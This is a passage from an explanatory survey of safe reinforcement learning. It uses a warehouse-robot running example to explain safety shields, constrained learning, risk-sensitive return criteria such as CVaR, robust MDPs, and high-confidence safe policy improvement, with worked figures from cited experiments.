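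Vignola and colleagues handle uncertainty by drawing a set of models that all fit what is known so far. Their algorithm runs a policy only if its expected cost stays below a threshold slightly under the allowed limit in every model. Suppose the limit is 10 and five models predict costs of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 12 for a policy. The average is 5.6, but the algorithm rejects the policy because one prediction exceeds the limit. As data accumulate, the models' predictions converge and the algorithm can accept policies it would have rejected earlier. It also requires each policy to gather a minimum amount of information, and it stops exploring when no safe policy can do so.

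In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with five runs each, this method stayed within the limit in every episode. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. On a race car, over three runs, the full method improved on the starting policy's reward and stayed within the limit, while the simpler version incurred higher costs.

Both algorithms limit expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. But with high probability, the limit holds for every policy the agent uses while it learns, not just the last one, which the methods that keep average harm under a limit do not guarantee. In Vignola and colleagues' car experiment, the cost was the energy lost in collisions with the obstacle. A positive limit on that cost permits some collisions, which are acceptable with tyres but would not be with people.

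The guarantees also depend on assumptions that are hard to check on a real car. The starting policy has to be safe in every environment the initial model allows, and the model's estimate of its own uncertainty has to be right. On the cars, both teams used groups of neural networks and treated disagreement among the networks as a sign of uncertainty. This worked in the experiments, but the proofs don't show that it always will.

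### Lower returns, and when protection costs little

A shield that rejects too many actions makes the agent useless. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured a milder form of this problem. With few samples, their robust shields kept violations well below the permitted rate but lowered the reward. With more samples, the reward fell less.

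Vignola and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes close to the best policy it can reach from its starting point through a continuous series of safe policies. The agent may never find a better policy if every gradual change towards it passes through unsafe ones.

Protecting an agent does not always reduce its performance. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, the protected agents earned more than the unprotected ones early in training and learned about as fast or faster, partly because they had fewer actions to try. When the designers also subtracted a small penalty from the reward for each correction, the protected agents' final returns exceeded the unprotected agents' average.

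This result probably overstates how well the methods work in general, because the pendulum and the drone earn the most reward by balancing in the middle of the safe region. But safety and return conflict for a delivery robot whose shortest route crosses the walkway, and no shield can recover the deliveries it loses by taking the longer route.

Wendl and colleagues also offer a partial guarantee about returns. They prove that the total return lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. A warehouse could still have a bad week early on, because the proof doesn't set a minimum return for any particular episode.

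### Training with a filter and then removing it

A policy trained with a safety filter may never learn to act safely without it. In the barrier example, the robot is 2 metres from the walkway and the filter caps its speed at 1 metre per second. Requests for 1.2, 1.5 and 3 metres per second all produce the same movement and the same reward. If the best speed is 0.8 metres per second, the rewards for requests around 3 don't show the policy that slowing down would help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

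Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train an agent with a safety filter. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm receives only the requested action and its result. The other treats it as part of the policy, so the algorithm calculates how a change in the requested action would change the filtered action. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same either way.

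Action aliasing affects learning differently depending on whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. If it is part of the policy, the gradient is zero when requesting a slightly lower speed would change nothing, so the policy isn't updated in that direction. If it is part of the environment, a perfect estimate of future return would also have zero gradient there, but real estimates have errors, which can create enough of a gradient for learning to continue.

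The experiments covered a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building's energy management, with seven training runs for each setting. With A2C, an algorithm whose policy samples actions from a learned distribution, treating the filter as part of the environment gave the same results as putting it inside the policy. With TD3, whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged on the harder tasks. The filter still blocked unsafe actions in those runs, but performance was not dependable, because the same training recipe gave a good policy in one run and a poor one in another.

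The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. A request for 3 metres per second then scores worse than a request for 1.2, even though the robot moves at the same speed. Markgraf and colleagues tested two such remedies for the filter inside the policy. With TD3 and the better remedy, this filter did at least as well as the filter in the environment with its own penalty. They reported the best of four penalty strengths for each method, so a team that can't try several should expect worse results. With A2C, penalties slightly lowered returns on the navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles.

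A penalty makes the policy rely on the filter less, but it doesn't prove that the policy is safe without the filter. Krasowski and colleagues state that safety is guaranteed only while the filter stands between the agent and the environment. The simplest solution is to keep the filter in place after training. A warehouse that does this has to maintain the filter as long as the robot is in service, and it may not notice if the underlying policy gets worse.

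*SafeAdapt* makes this last objection: a shield can hide the fact that a policy has forgotten how to behave safely. Its alternative is to restrict the policy's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, when the agent moves to a new task:

1. List the safe actions in every state of the old task where some action is unsafe.
2. Find a range around each parameter such that any combination of values within the ranges still gives a policy that chooses a safe action in all those states.
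3. Train on the new task, and after every update move any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

The second step uses a sufficient condition for choosing a safe action. Suppose no state has more than three safe actions. If the safe actions in a state have a combined probability above 75%, at least one of them must have a probability above 25%, while every unsafe action has a probability below 25%. An agent that always takes its most likely action will then take a safe one.

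*SafeAdapt* tested this on two small grid worlds, with ten runs each. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes in the ice. After ordinary retraining on a new map, its policy was still safe in 88% of the states that mattered on the old map, but it avoided the holes in only 10% of its episodes there. With restricted parameters, both figures stayed at 100%, and the agent learned the new map equally well.

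The second grid world, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, shows that returns can fall even when such a guarantee holds. After retraining with restricted parameters, the agent remained perfectly safe on the old task, but its return there fell from 1.96 to 0.91. Unrestricted retraining led to the same return, so the restriction neither caused nor prevented the loss.

The certificate also covers only the old task. While the agent learns the new map, it can still fall into holes that weren't on the old one. Restricting the parameters therefore complements a shield on the new task but can't replace it.

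### When the model is wrong

A hard guarantee holds for the real robot only if the model includes everything the robot might do. If the model assumes dry concrete and someone spills oil, an action that passed every check may still make the robot slide onto the walkway.

Designers can allow for a model's inaccuracy by giving it a margin of error. Krasowski and colleagues recommend simple models with a generous error term, together with tests that compare the model's predictions with recordings of the real system. If a recorded movement falls outside the predicted range, the range is too narrow. A wider margin covers more unexpected behavior but blocks more actions, so one drawback is lower returns.

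The robot can also test the model while working. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that checks whether recent movements match the model's predictions. A later version starts with several candidate models and needs only one of them to be correct. The check can't undo a violation that happens when the predictions first fail, but it can warn the operators before the robot relies on the same mistake again.

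A shield that receives the wrong position for the agent can allow an unsafe action, because it checks whether the action would be safe at that position. Krasowski and colleagues therefore argue that the system that interprets the sensors must also be verified, to ensure that its errors stay within the limits the shield assumes.

Other people's behaviour also limits what a safety proof can guarantee. If a worker steps directly in front of a moving robot, the robot may be unable to avoid contact. Designers often settle for a weaker requirement such as "legal safety", which for a self-driving car means that it doesn't cause a collision through its own fault. Someone can still be hurt in a collision even if the proof holds.

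## Making returns steadier and less sensitive to model errors

A warehouse robot may earn a low return even if it never reaches the walkway. A spill may make the floor more slippery than the designers assumed, or the floor may be dry but pallets happen to block the aisles. The two cases look equally bad in the logs, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

### Chance and ignorance

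Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. More information reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, a distinction that *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also makes. The blocked aisles are an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Even if the designers know from years of records that pallets block the main aisle on 5% of shifts, they can't predict which shifts, and another year of records wouldn't help. The uncertainty about the slippery floor is epistemic, because nobody has measured how often the wheels slip on it, and a few hundred test drives would give a good estimate.

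A designer can deal with chance by looking at the whole distribution of returns in one environment and choosing a criterion that gives more weight to the bad ones. If the designer doesn't know which of several environments is the real one, the aim is a policy with a good expected return in all of them. Such a policy can still handle chance badly, because it may have the same expected return in every plausible environment and fail in one run out of twenty.

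### Scoring a return that varies by chance

Suppose the robot can take one of three routes. The short route earns 100 points a shift, but on 5% of shifts the robot gets stuck and ends with −100. The long route always earns 80. The loading-bay route also earns 80, but on 5% of shifts an urgent order raises the return to 280.

Writing R for the return, designers can score each route in four cautious ways:

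- **Worst-case return:** the lowest return that can occur.
- **Mean minus variance:** E[R] − k · Var(R), where k sets how much variability counts.
- **Exponential utility:** −(1/β) · log E[e^(−βR)], where a larger β means more caution.
- **CVaR:** the average return over the worst share α of episodes, such as the worst 10%.

| Criterion | Short route | Long route | Loading-bay route |
|---|---|---|---|
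| Expected return | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Worst-case return | −100 | 80 | 80 |
| Mean minus variance, k = 0.01 | 71 | 80 | 71 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.01 | 72 | 80 | 84 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The short route and the loading-bay route have the same mean return, 90, and the same variance, 1,900, so mean minus variance gives them the same score and ranks both below the long route. Yet the loading-bay route never earns less than the long route and sometimes earns far more. It ranks lower because variance penalizes returns above the mean as heavily as returns equally far below it.

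García and Fernández list this among several objections to variance. Variance can also understate the risk from rare but severe events, and finding the policy with the best mean minus variance is NP-hard in general. They report a similar difficulty with the Sharpe ratio. In an investment problem that Castro and colleagues studied, an agent using the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the asset that could default.

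A variance penalty can still work well when most of the variability comes from something worth avoiding. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) tested one on a navigation task with a puddle that makes returns erratic. Over ten training runs, the penalty reduced the variance of the return by 40–50% while the mean stayed about the same. The agent without a penalty went through the puddle, while the penalised agents went around it. The paper offers two ways to estimate the variance. One suits uncertainty from chance, such as sensor noise, and the other may work better when the uncertainty comes from sparse data.

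To calculate the CVaR of the short route, take its worst 10% of shifts. Half of them end at −100 and the other half at 100, so they average 0. The worst 5% average −100. In general, CVaR averages the lowest quantiles of the return:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) · ∫₀^α VaR_x(R) dx

Value at risk, or VaR_x, is the highest return among the worst share x of returns. On its own, it can miss a disaster completely. For the short route, the value at risk at 10% is 100, because the robot gets stuck on fewer than 10% of shifts. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give this as a reason for optimising CVaR instead of a single quantile.

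### The sign of the caution parameter

For small β, exponential utility is approximately E[R] − (β/2) · Var(R), so it behaves like a variance penalty. With a larger β, the lowest returns largely determine the score. At β = 0.1, the short route scores −70, and as β grows further, its score approaches its worst return, −100. Exponential utility therefore equates risk with variance only when β is small, although García and Fernández say that all methods of this type do so. In the table, the loading-bay route has the highest exponential utility and the short route has the lowest, although their variances are equal.

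The 2015 survey is inconsistent about the sign of β. In its general definition, a positive β means caution, but its formula for exponential utility, (1/β) · log E[e^(βR)], penalises variability only when β is negative. Anyone who chooses a positive β to make an agent cautious will therefore train it to seek variable returns if they use this formula. The list above puts a minus sign in front of β in both places in the formula, so that positive values mean caution.

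Exponential utility also has a practical drawback. Mihatsch and Neuneier note in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that there is no obvious way to build a model-free algorithm for it, one that learns directly from experience without estimating transition probabilities. García and Fernández mention Borkar's version of Q-learning as an exception.

### How much pessimism is too much

In 1994, reinforcement learning researchers mostly ignored these alternatives. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a "treacherous" basis for decisions and proposed using the worst case instead. In Heger's example of two policies, choosing the steady one lowers the expected return by one point, from 311 + 2γ to 310 + 2γ, but raises the worst return by 266, from 44 + 2γ to 310 + 2γ. Even a slightly cautious agent would prefer the steady policy.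 If the designer gives the worst case a weight of 1% and the expected return 99%, the riskier policy scores about 308 + 2γ, compared with 310 + 2γ for the steady one.

Heger's algorithm, Q̂-learning, estimates the worst-case return of each action a in each state s. After every step it applies this update:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′) )

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The algorithm keeps the lower of its old estimate and the new one, so an estimate can fall but never rise. If the robot gets stuck once on the short route, the estimate for that route drops to −100 and stays there, even after a thousand good shifts.

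According to García and Fernández, Gaskett (2003) tested Q̂-learning on a cliff-edge grid where actions had random effects. The agent showed "extreme pessimism", which could do more harm than good, and never reached the goal. This is probably because bad luck could push the agent over the edge on any route, so every route had the same worst case and the agent had no reason to prefer the one that led to the goal.

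Gaskett's compromise values the next state by a weighted average of its best and worst available actions. With equal weights, the agent was about as pessimistic as before but reached the goal in some cases. Heger instead proposed ignoring low returns whose probability is below a chosen level. This has the same weakness as value at risk. With a level of 6%, the short route's stuck shifts are ignored and the route scores 100.

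Mihatsch and Neuneier call the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive", and they are right about most delivery robots, because almost any route could conceivably end with no deliveries. The criterion makes more sense when the possible outcomes are few and known, as in Heger's example.

### Training on the worst episodes

CVaR avoids extreme pessimism because a very rare event affects it only a little. The standard way to train for it has three steps:

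1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Rank the episodes by return and keep only the worst share α.
3. Update the policy to improve the returns of those episodes.

With α = 5%, the algorithm discards 95% of episodes, so it needs far more data than ordinary training. It also discards the most successful episodes, which might have shown the agent what to do. Greenberg and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success". If the remaining episodes are all equally bad, as they often are early in training, their returns don't show how to improve.

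Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but treat any return above a cap as equal to the cap. With a cap of 80, the short route scores 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × (−100) = 71, while the long route still scores 80. They prove that maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR if the cap equals the value at risk of the best policy. This value is unknown before training, so the algorithm estimates it from recent episodes.

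One of their tests is a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens, makes six bets and wins each with probability 0.8. Betting everything every time gives the highest expected return, but the agent finishes with 1,024 tokens in about 26% of games and with nothing in the rest. The standard CVaR algorithm learned to bet almost nothing. Return Capping found a policy with better results in the worst 20% of games. A CVaR policy may need to depend on the rewards so far, because an agent that has already won 100 tokens can survive losing a bet that would ruin one with 16. Mead and colleagues therefore add the running total of rewards to the state.

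In a second test, the agent has to cross a maze. It loses 1 point per step and earns 16 at the goal. In 20% of episodes, a guard stands on the shortest path and imposes a random penalty that averages 32 points. The best policy for expected return takes the shortest path despite the guard, while the best policy for CVaR takes a longer route that avoids it. Return Capping learned the longer route in all six training runs. A CVaR version of PPO learned it in two runs, learned the path past the guard in one, and never learned to reach the goal in the other three. The standard CVaR algorithm didn't reach the goal in any run.

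Luo and Delage got less consistent results from Return Capping on a similar maze. Over ten runs, it earned high returns but did not always learn the cautious path. Their own method learned that path reliably. It combines CVaR with an objective based on quantiles, which lets it learn from all episodes. On a lunar landing task where touching down on the right added a large random reward, their method was the only one that landed on the left nearly every time. Luo and Delage updated the policy after only 20 episodes and rewrote the competing methods to match, which may explain part of the difference from Mead and colleagues' results.

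Training for steady returns can be unreliable. On a driving task, two of eight runs of the CVaR version of PPO never learned to reach the destination, and Mead and colleagues left those two out of their main comparison. A company that trains only one policy with this algorithm could easily get a useless one. Both groups also designed or altered their tasks so that the cautious policy would differ clearly from the policy with the highest average return. On tasks where the two policies are more alike, the benefit could be much smaller.

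### Planning for the worst plausible model

All these criteria assume that the agent trains with the right probabilities. If the wheels slip twice as often on the real floor as in the simulator, the worst 10% of simulated shifts won't show how bad the real ones can be. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. The agent looks for the policy π with the best expected return under the worst member P of the set 𝒫:

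max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

It's possible to solve this one state at a time. If U(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for the next state after action a in state s, the robust value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) }

For each action, the calculation finds the plausible probabilities that give the lowest expected return. It then picks the action for which this lowest return is highest. Suppose the robot can take a ramp, where the rest of the shift is worth 100 points if the wheels hold and 0 if they slip, or a corridor, where it is always worth 85. The chance of slipping estimated from tests is 10%, but the data fit anything from 5% to 20%. Ignoring discounting and immediate rewards, the ramp is worth 90 by the best estimate and 80 in the worst plausible case, so a standard agent takes the ramp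 and a robust one takes the corridor.

If further tests narrow the range of slip rates to 8–12%, the ramp's worst-case average return rises to 88 and the robust agent takes the ramp too. Collecting data makes a robust agent less cautious, whereas a CVaR agent would be just as cautious even if it knew the slip rate exactly. A robust Markov decision process assumes the worst model in the range but averages over chance outcomes, so the robust agent's return would still vary. With a 10% chance of slipping, the return would be 0 about one time in ten.

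The recursion works because applying it repeatedly brings any initial guess closer to the right values. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that dynamic programming, the standard method for solving such recursions, finds the solution if the uncertainty set is known exactly. The method requires the set for each state and action to be independent of the others, which researchers call rectangularity. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this assumption to keep the problem tractable.

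Independence can add needless pessimism. Suppose a draught through the warehouse doors blows from the left on some days and from the right on others, but never changes direction during a shift. With independent sets, the calculation allows the draught to blow from the left in one aisle and from the right in the next, whichever is worse for the robot, so the agent prepares for conditions that can't occur in the same shift.

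The choice of uncertainty set matters even more. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the robust value is a lower bound on the true value, and that designers can choose the set's size from statistical confidence intervals or their knowledge of the task. The bound holds only if the set contains the true probabilities. A larger set is more likely to contain them but also makes the agent more cautious. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) describes another common approach, which is to train several models on the same data and use their different predictions as the set. If all the models make the same mistake, the set does not contain the true probabilities.

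Designers can also plan for a range of possible models rather than only the worst one. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the unknown probabilities as random and applies a risk measure to the results. With ten equally likely models, for example, a designer could score a policy by its average return over the three models where it does worst. The paper identifies which risk measures still allow a solution by dynamic programming.

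Methods for handling chance and methods for handling ignorance overlap mathematically. The short route's CVaR at 10% is 0, which is also its expected return if the probability of getting stuck is 50% instead of 5%. In general, CVaR at 10% equals the worst expected return when any outcome may be up to ten times as likely as the model predicts. García and Fernández report a similar equivalence between exponential utility and robust Markov decision processes. A CVaR agent is therefore partly protected against model errors. But the factor of ten comes from the choice of α, not from data about the floor, so it may be far too large or too small.

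### Varied and adversarial simulators

Complex robots have too many states for an exact robust calculation, so engineers often vary the simulator instead. In domain randomisation, the program draws new values for physical parameters such as friction, load and motor strength in each training episode. In adversarial training, a second learning program disturbs the robot, for example by pushing it, and receives more reward when the robot receives less. Training alternates between the two programs.

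Domain randomisation maximises the average return over the simulators, while adversarial training maximises the return under the worst disturbance. Suppose one policy earns 100 in nine simulators and 20 in a tenth, and another earns 90 in all ten. Domain randomisation favours the first policy because it averages 92, whereas a worst-case method favours the second because its lowest return is 90. If the tenth simulator represents an unusual floor, the first policy does slightly better on common floors, but a robot that works on the unusual one will fail every day.

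Adversarial training is harder to run. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez note that the agent's and adversary's abilities must be balanced, since an agent that fails every time learns little. Mead and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how cautious the resulting policy is. A designer can explain exactly what training for CVaR at 10% means, but can't restate "trained against pushes of up to 50 newtons" in terms of returns.

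Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones under 220 different disturbances. They trained each policy with its algorithm's own procedure, froze it and measured its average return on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. Under the mildest disturbances, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones. Under the most severe, where a designer would most want robust training to help, the lead shrank to 5.1 points, and both groups scored much lower than under the mildest.

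The type of disturbance an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. An algorithm trained with domain randomisation did best under changes in physics, as intended, but also when the robot's commands arrived late. One trained against an adversary that distorts its observations did best under that disturbance, but also when its actions were distorted. When several disturbances occurred together, the best online and the best offline algorithm each fell below half its normal score. A team that has tested friction, sensor noise and delays separately therefore can't assume that its robot will cope with all three at once.

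A robust Markov decision process usually covers only the transition probabilities, so it also leaves out some disturbances, such as blurred camera images. These can matter more for dependable performance than errors in the physics model. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy that works from camera images and written instructions. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the strongest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur.

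### Steady returns and danger

None of these methods protects people if the reward leaves out the harm. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) demonstrates this with a tank that feeds a chemical plant. The plant works best when the outflow is 0.8, so the agent loses reward in proportion to the squared difference from 0.8. The tank's level must also stay between 0.25 and 0.75, but the reward doesn't depend on the level.

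A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 has a return of exactly 0, the highest possible, in every run, so its variance is zero and its mean, worst case and CVaR are also the best possible. But the inflow is heavy at the start. With average inflows, the level rises from 0.4 to 0.74 after four steps, just under the limit of 0.75. Because the inflows vary, the level is above the limit at that step in about 30% of runs.

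Geibel and Wysotzki tried an algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch with an adjustable level of caution. It learned to hold the outflow at 0.8 whatever the caution setting, because no policy has a better or steadier return. Their own algorithm instead limits the probability of leaving the permitted range. Setting that limit to 10% lowered the average return only slightly, from 0 to about −0.02.

Although this example is often cited against variance, it counts equally against every criterion that uses only the return. The robot that earns 10 on every shift while crossing the staff walkway shows the same problem. Variance also penalises good surprises, which exponential utility, CVaR and the worst case do not.

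A policy can also perform its task well but violate safety limits when conditions change. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a robot arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints too much. A version of PPO trained with domain randomisation scored 99.6% on the task, the same as an algorithm that also penalises possible violations of the joint limits. But the PPO version stayed within the limit on joint strain in 0% of episodes, compared with 84% for the other algorithm.

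When the reward does record the harm, a tail measure can serve both kinds of safety. In Mead and colleagues' maze, the guard's penalty is part of the return, so an agent that improves its worst episodes learns to avoid the guard. Designers can even turn a minimum CVaR into a limit on accidents. Suppose the return never exceeds 100 and any collision brings it down to −100 or lower. If the probability of a collision is p, and p is at most 10%, then

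CVaR over the worst 10% ≤ 100 − 2,000p

A CVaR of at least 90 therefore guarantees that the robot collides in no more than 0.5% of episodes. An expected return of at least 90 would allow collisions in up to 5%. Geibel and Wysotzki object to large penalties for accidents because designers can't tell how likely an accident will still be after training. This guarantee partly answers their objection.

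They also object to including in a plant's return a penalty for an explosion that could kill people. A designer who does set such a penalty still has to make sure that every accident lowers the return by that much. If a collision only lowers the return from 100 to 80, perhaps because the sensors register it as a brief stop, the robot can hit something in 5% of episodes and still have a CVaR of 90.

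## Replacing a policy without making performance worse

Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots already works well, and the team estimates from a year of logs that another policy would deliver more crates. The team won't know the new policy's true expected return until they deploy it, and if their estimate is too high, every robot could get worse on the same day. CVaR training and robust planning don't remove this risk, because neither compares the new policy with the one it replaces. A bad policy can also stay in use for a long time. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet Des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that in crop management or clinical tests, several years may pass before anyone can judge the result.

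### A guarantee about the switch

Philip Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), calls a learning algorithm safe if it has only a low probability of proposing a bad policy. The user decides what "bad" means by choosing a floor for the expected return, and decides what "low" means by choosing δ. If J(π_new) is the new policy's expected return and J_min is the floor, the requirement is:

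P( J(π_new) ≥ J_min ) ≥ 1 − δ

The team can set the minimum acceptable return at the current policy's expected return, or slightly lower if it can accept a small loss. If the algorithm finds no candidate that is good enough, the team keeps the current policy, and this doesn't count as a failure. An algorithm that never proposes a new policy therefore meets the requirement, even though it never improves performance.

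The guarantee is probabilistic because the logs are a random sample of what could have happened, and an unlucky sample can make a poor policy look good. With δ = 0.05, the chance of getting a sample that leads to a policy below the floor is at most 5%.

Even so, more than 5% of switches can be mistakes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 teams have a candidate below the floor and the other 100 have a good one. If 5% of the bad candidates and 20% of the good ones pass the test, 45 teams switch to a worse policy and 20 to a better one. The 45 teams that made a mistake are 4.5% of all teams but about 69% of those that switched. A team that rarely finds good candidates should therefore choose a smaller δ.

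The guarantee also covers only the average return. *Lecture 12* (Brunskill, 2018), a set of course slides, compares a policy that earns 999 or 1,000 with equal probability to one that has a one-in-a-million chance of earning a billion and otherwise earns nothing. The second policy has the higher expected return, 1,000 against 999.5, so replacing the first with it would satisfy the requirement, even though it would earn nothing almost every time.

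### Testing a candidate against the floor

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn the requirement into a procedure:

1. Split the recorded episodes into a training set and a test set. They put a fifth in the training set.
2. Search for a good policy using only the training set, and pick one candidate.
3. Estimate the candidate's expected return from the test set.
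4. Subtract a margin for chance, which gives a lower bound that holds with probability 1 − δ.
5. Switch if the lower bound reaches the floor. Otherwise, keep the current policy.

The split matters because a search through many policies will find some that look good by luck. If the team tested two bad candidates on the same data and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10%. With thousands of candidates, a false pass could be almost certain. Testing only one candidate on the held-back data avoids this problem.

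The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent returns all lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected return ≥ average return − b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the floor is 0.70 and δ = 0.05. Suppose also, for now, that the team can try the candidate directly, for example in a closed-off part of the warehouse. If its average return is 0.75 after 100 trials, the margin is 0.12 and the lower bound is 0.63, so the team keeps the old policy. If the average is still 0.75 after 1,000 trials, the margin is 0.04 and the lower bound is 0.71, so the team switches.

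The candidate was equally good both times, but 100 trials weren't enough to show it; the team would have needed about 600. The number of trials required grows with the square of the precision the team needs, so a candidate that beat the floor by only 0.01 would need about 15,000.

### Estimating a return from another policy's records

If a trial of the candidate is too risky, the team has to estimate its return from episodes that the old policy produced. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to episodes that the new policy would produce more often. For an episode with return R, the weighted return is

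R · [ π_new(a₀|s₀) / π_old(a₀|s₀) ] · [ π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁) ] · …

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy picks action a in state s, and there is one ratio for every step.

Suppose a robot chooses between a ramp and a corridor once per shift. The old policy takes the ramp on 10% of shifts, and the new one would take it on 50%. Ramp shifts therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and corridor shifts get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the average return is 0.9 on ramp shifts and 0.6 on corridor shifts, the old policy averages 0.63. The average weighted return is 0.1 × 5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.75, which is what the new policy would average.

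The estimate is right on average, but the weights make it much less certain. A weighted return can be as high as 5, so b is 5 instead of 1. With 1,000 episodes, the margin grows from 0.04 to 0.19, and the lower bound falls to 0.56. To raise the lower bound to the floor of 0.70, the team would need about 15,000 recorded shifts, compared with 600 direct trials.

An episode's weight is the product of the ratios for its choices, so twenty choices with a ratio of 5 each would give a weight of about 95 trillion. Hoeffding's bound depends on the largest possible value, even if no episode in the data reaches it.

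*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) demonstrates this on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The test used 100,000 episodes of 20 steps each, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, which is valid but useless because the return can't be negative.

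To solve this, they cap the weighted returns, replacing every value above a cap c with c. This cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The cap then replaces the enormous b in the margin. A cap that is too low cuts away real returns, while one that is too high makes the margin wide again. They choose the cap with a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest. On mountain car, the best cap was around 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154.

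A cap can't make up for actions missing from the logs. If the old policy never takes the ramp, importance sampling underestimates the return of any policy that would. The lower bound still holds if returns can't be negative, but a good candidate will probably fail the test. A team that wants to evaluate new policies this way therefore needs a current policy that varies its actions a little, which is itself risky on a real floor.

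### The digital-marketing experiment

Thomas and his co-authors, two of whom worked at Adobe, also tested the method on choosing advertisements. They trained a simulator on real data from a Fortune 50 company's website. For each visitor, the policy chose between two groups of advertisements up to 20 times and earned 1 point per click. Clicks were rare, so most episodes had a return of zero.

The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of roughly 12%. From 2 million episodes of the old policy, Thomas and colleagues calculated a 95% lower bound of 0.077 for the new one. The certified improvement was so small that it might not have justified switching. Another 3 million episodes raised their bound to 0.0803, while Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

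A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day could feasibly collect two million episodes. A warehouse robot that works two shifts a day would need more than 2,700 years if each shift were one episode, although the warehouse could instead count each delivery as an episode and pool the logs of many robots.

Better estimators reduce these numbers. In a version of the marketing problem in Thomas's dissertation, 100,000 episodes gave a lower bound of 0.00447 clicks per advertisement for the new policy, above the old policy's observed rate of 0.00432. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill combine importance sampling with a learned model of the environment and report squared errors that are often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods.

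A team can also accept an approximate guarantee. Student's t-test assumes that the average weighted return follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true with enough data. The bootstrap estimates the spread of the average by resampling the recorded episodes thousands of times. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use these methods "semi-safe". On mountain car, the exact method needed 900 episodes to find a better policy, or 400 with extra precautions against overfitting, while the bootstrap needed as few as 50. The tests wrongly passed a policy below the floor less than 0.6% of the time, well under the 5% limit. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) also uses approximate guarantees, because exact bounds need too much data in many problems, and applies the bootstrap to learned models of the environment.

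To improve the odds of passing, Thomas and colleagues search for the policy with the highest predicted return among those they expect to pass the test. When data are scarce, they also mix each candidate with the old policy. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4, an equal mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Mixing keeps the weights small, which makes the test more precise but limits how much the candidate can improve.

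### One update after another

The guarantee applies to each update separately. If a company retrains its robots every month with δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one bad update in a year can be as high as 60%. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the company would need δ = 0.05/12, or about 0.004, for each update. With Hoeffding's bound, this takes only about 1.8 times as many episodes per test.

If the floor allows each policy to be 2% worse than the one before it, twelve updates could reduce the return by more than a fifth even if every guarantee held. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues prevent this decline by keeping the floor fixed at the estimated return of the first policy.

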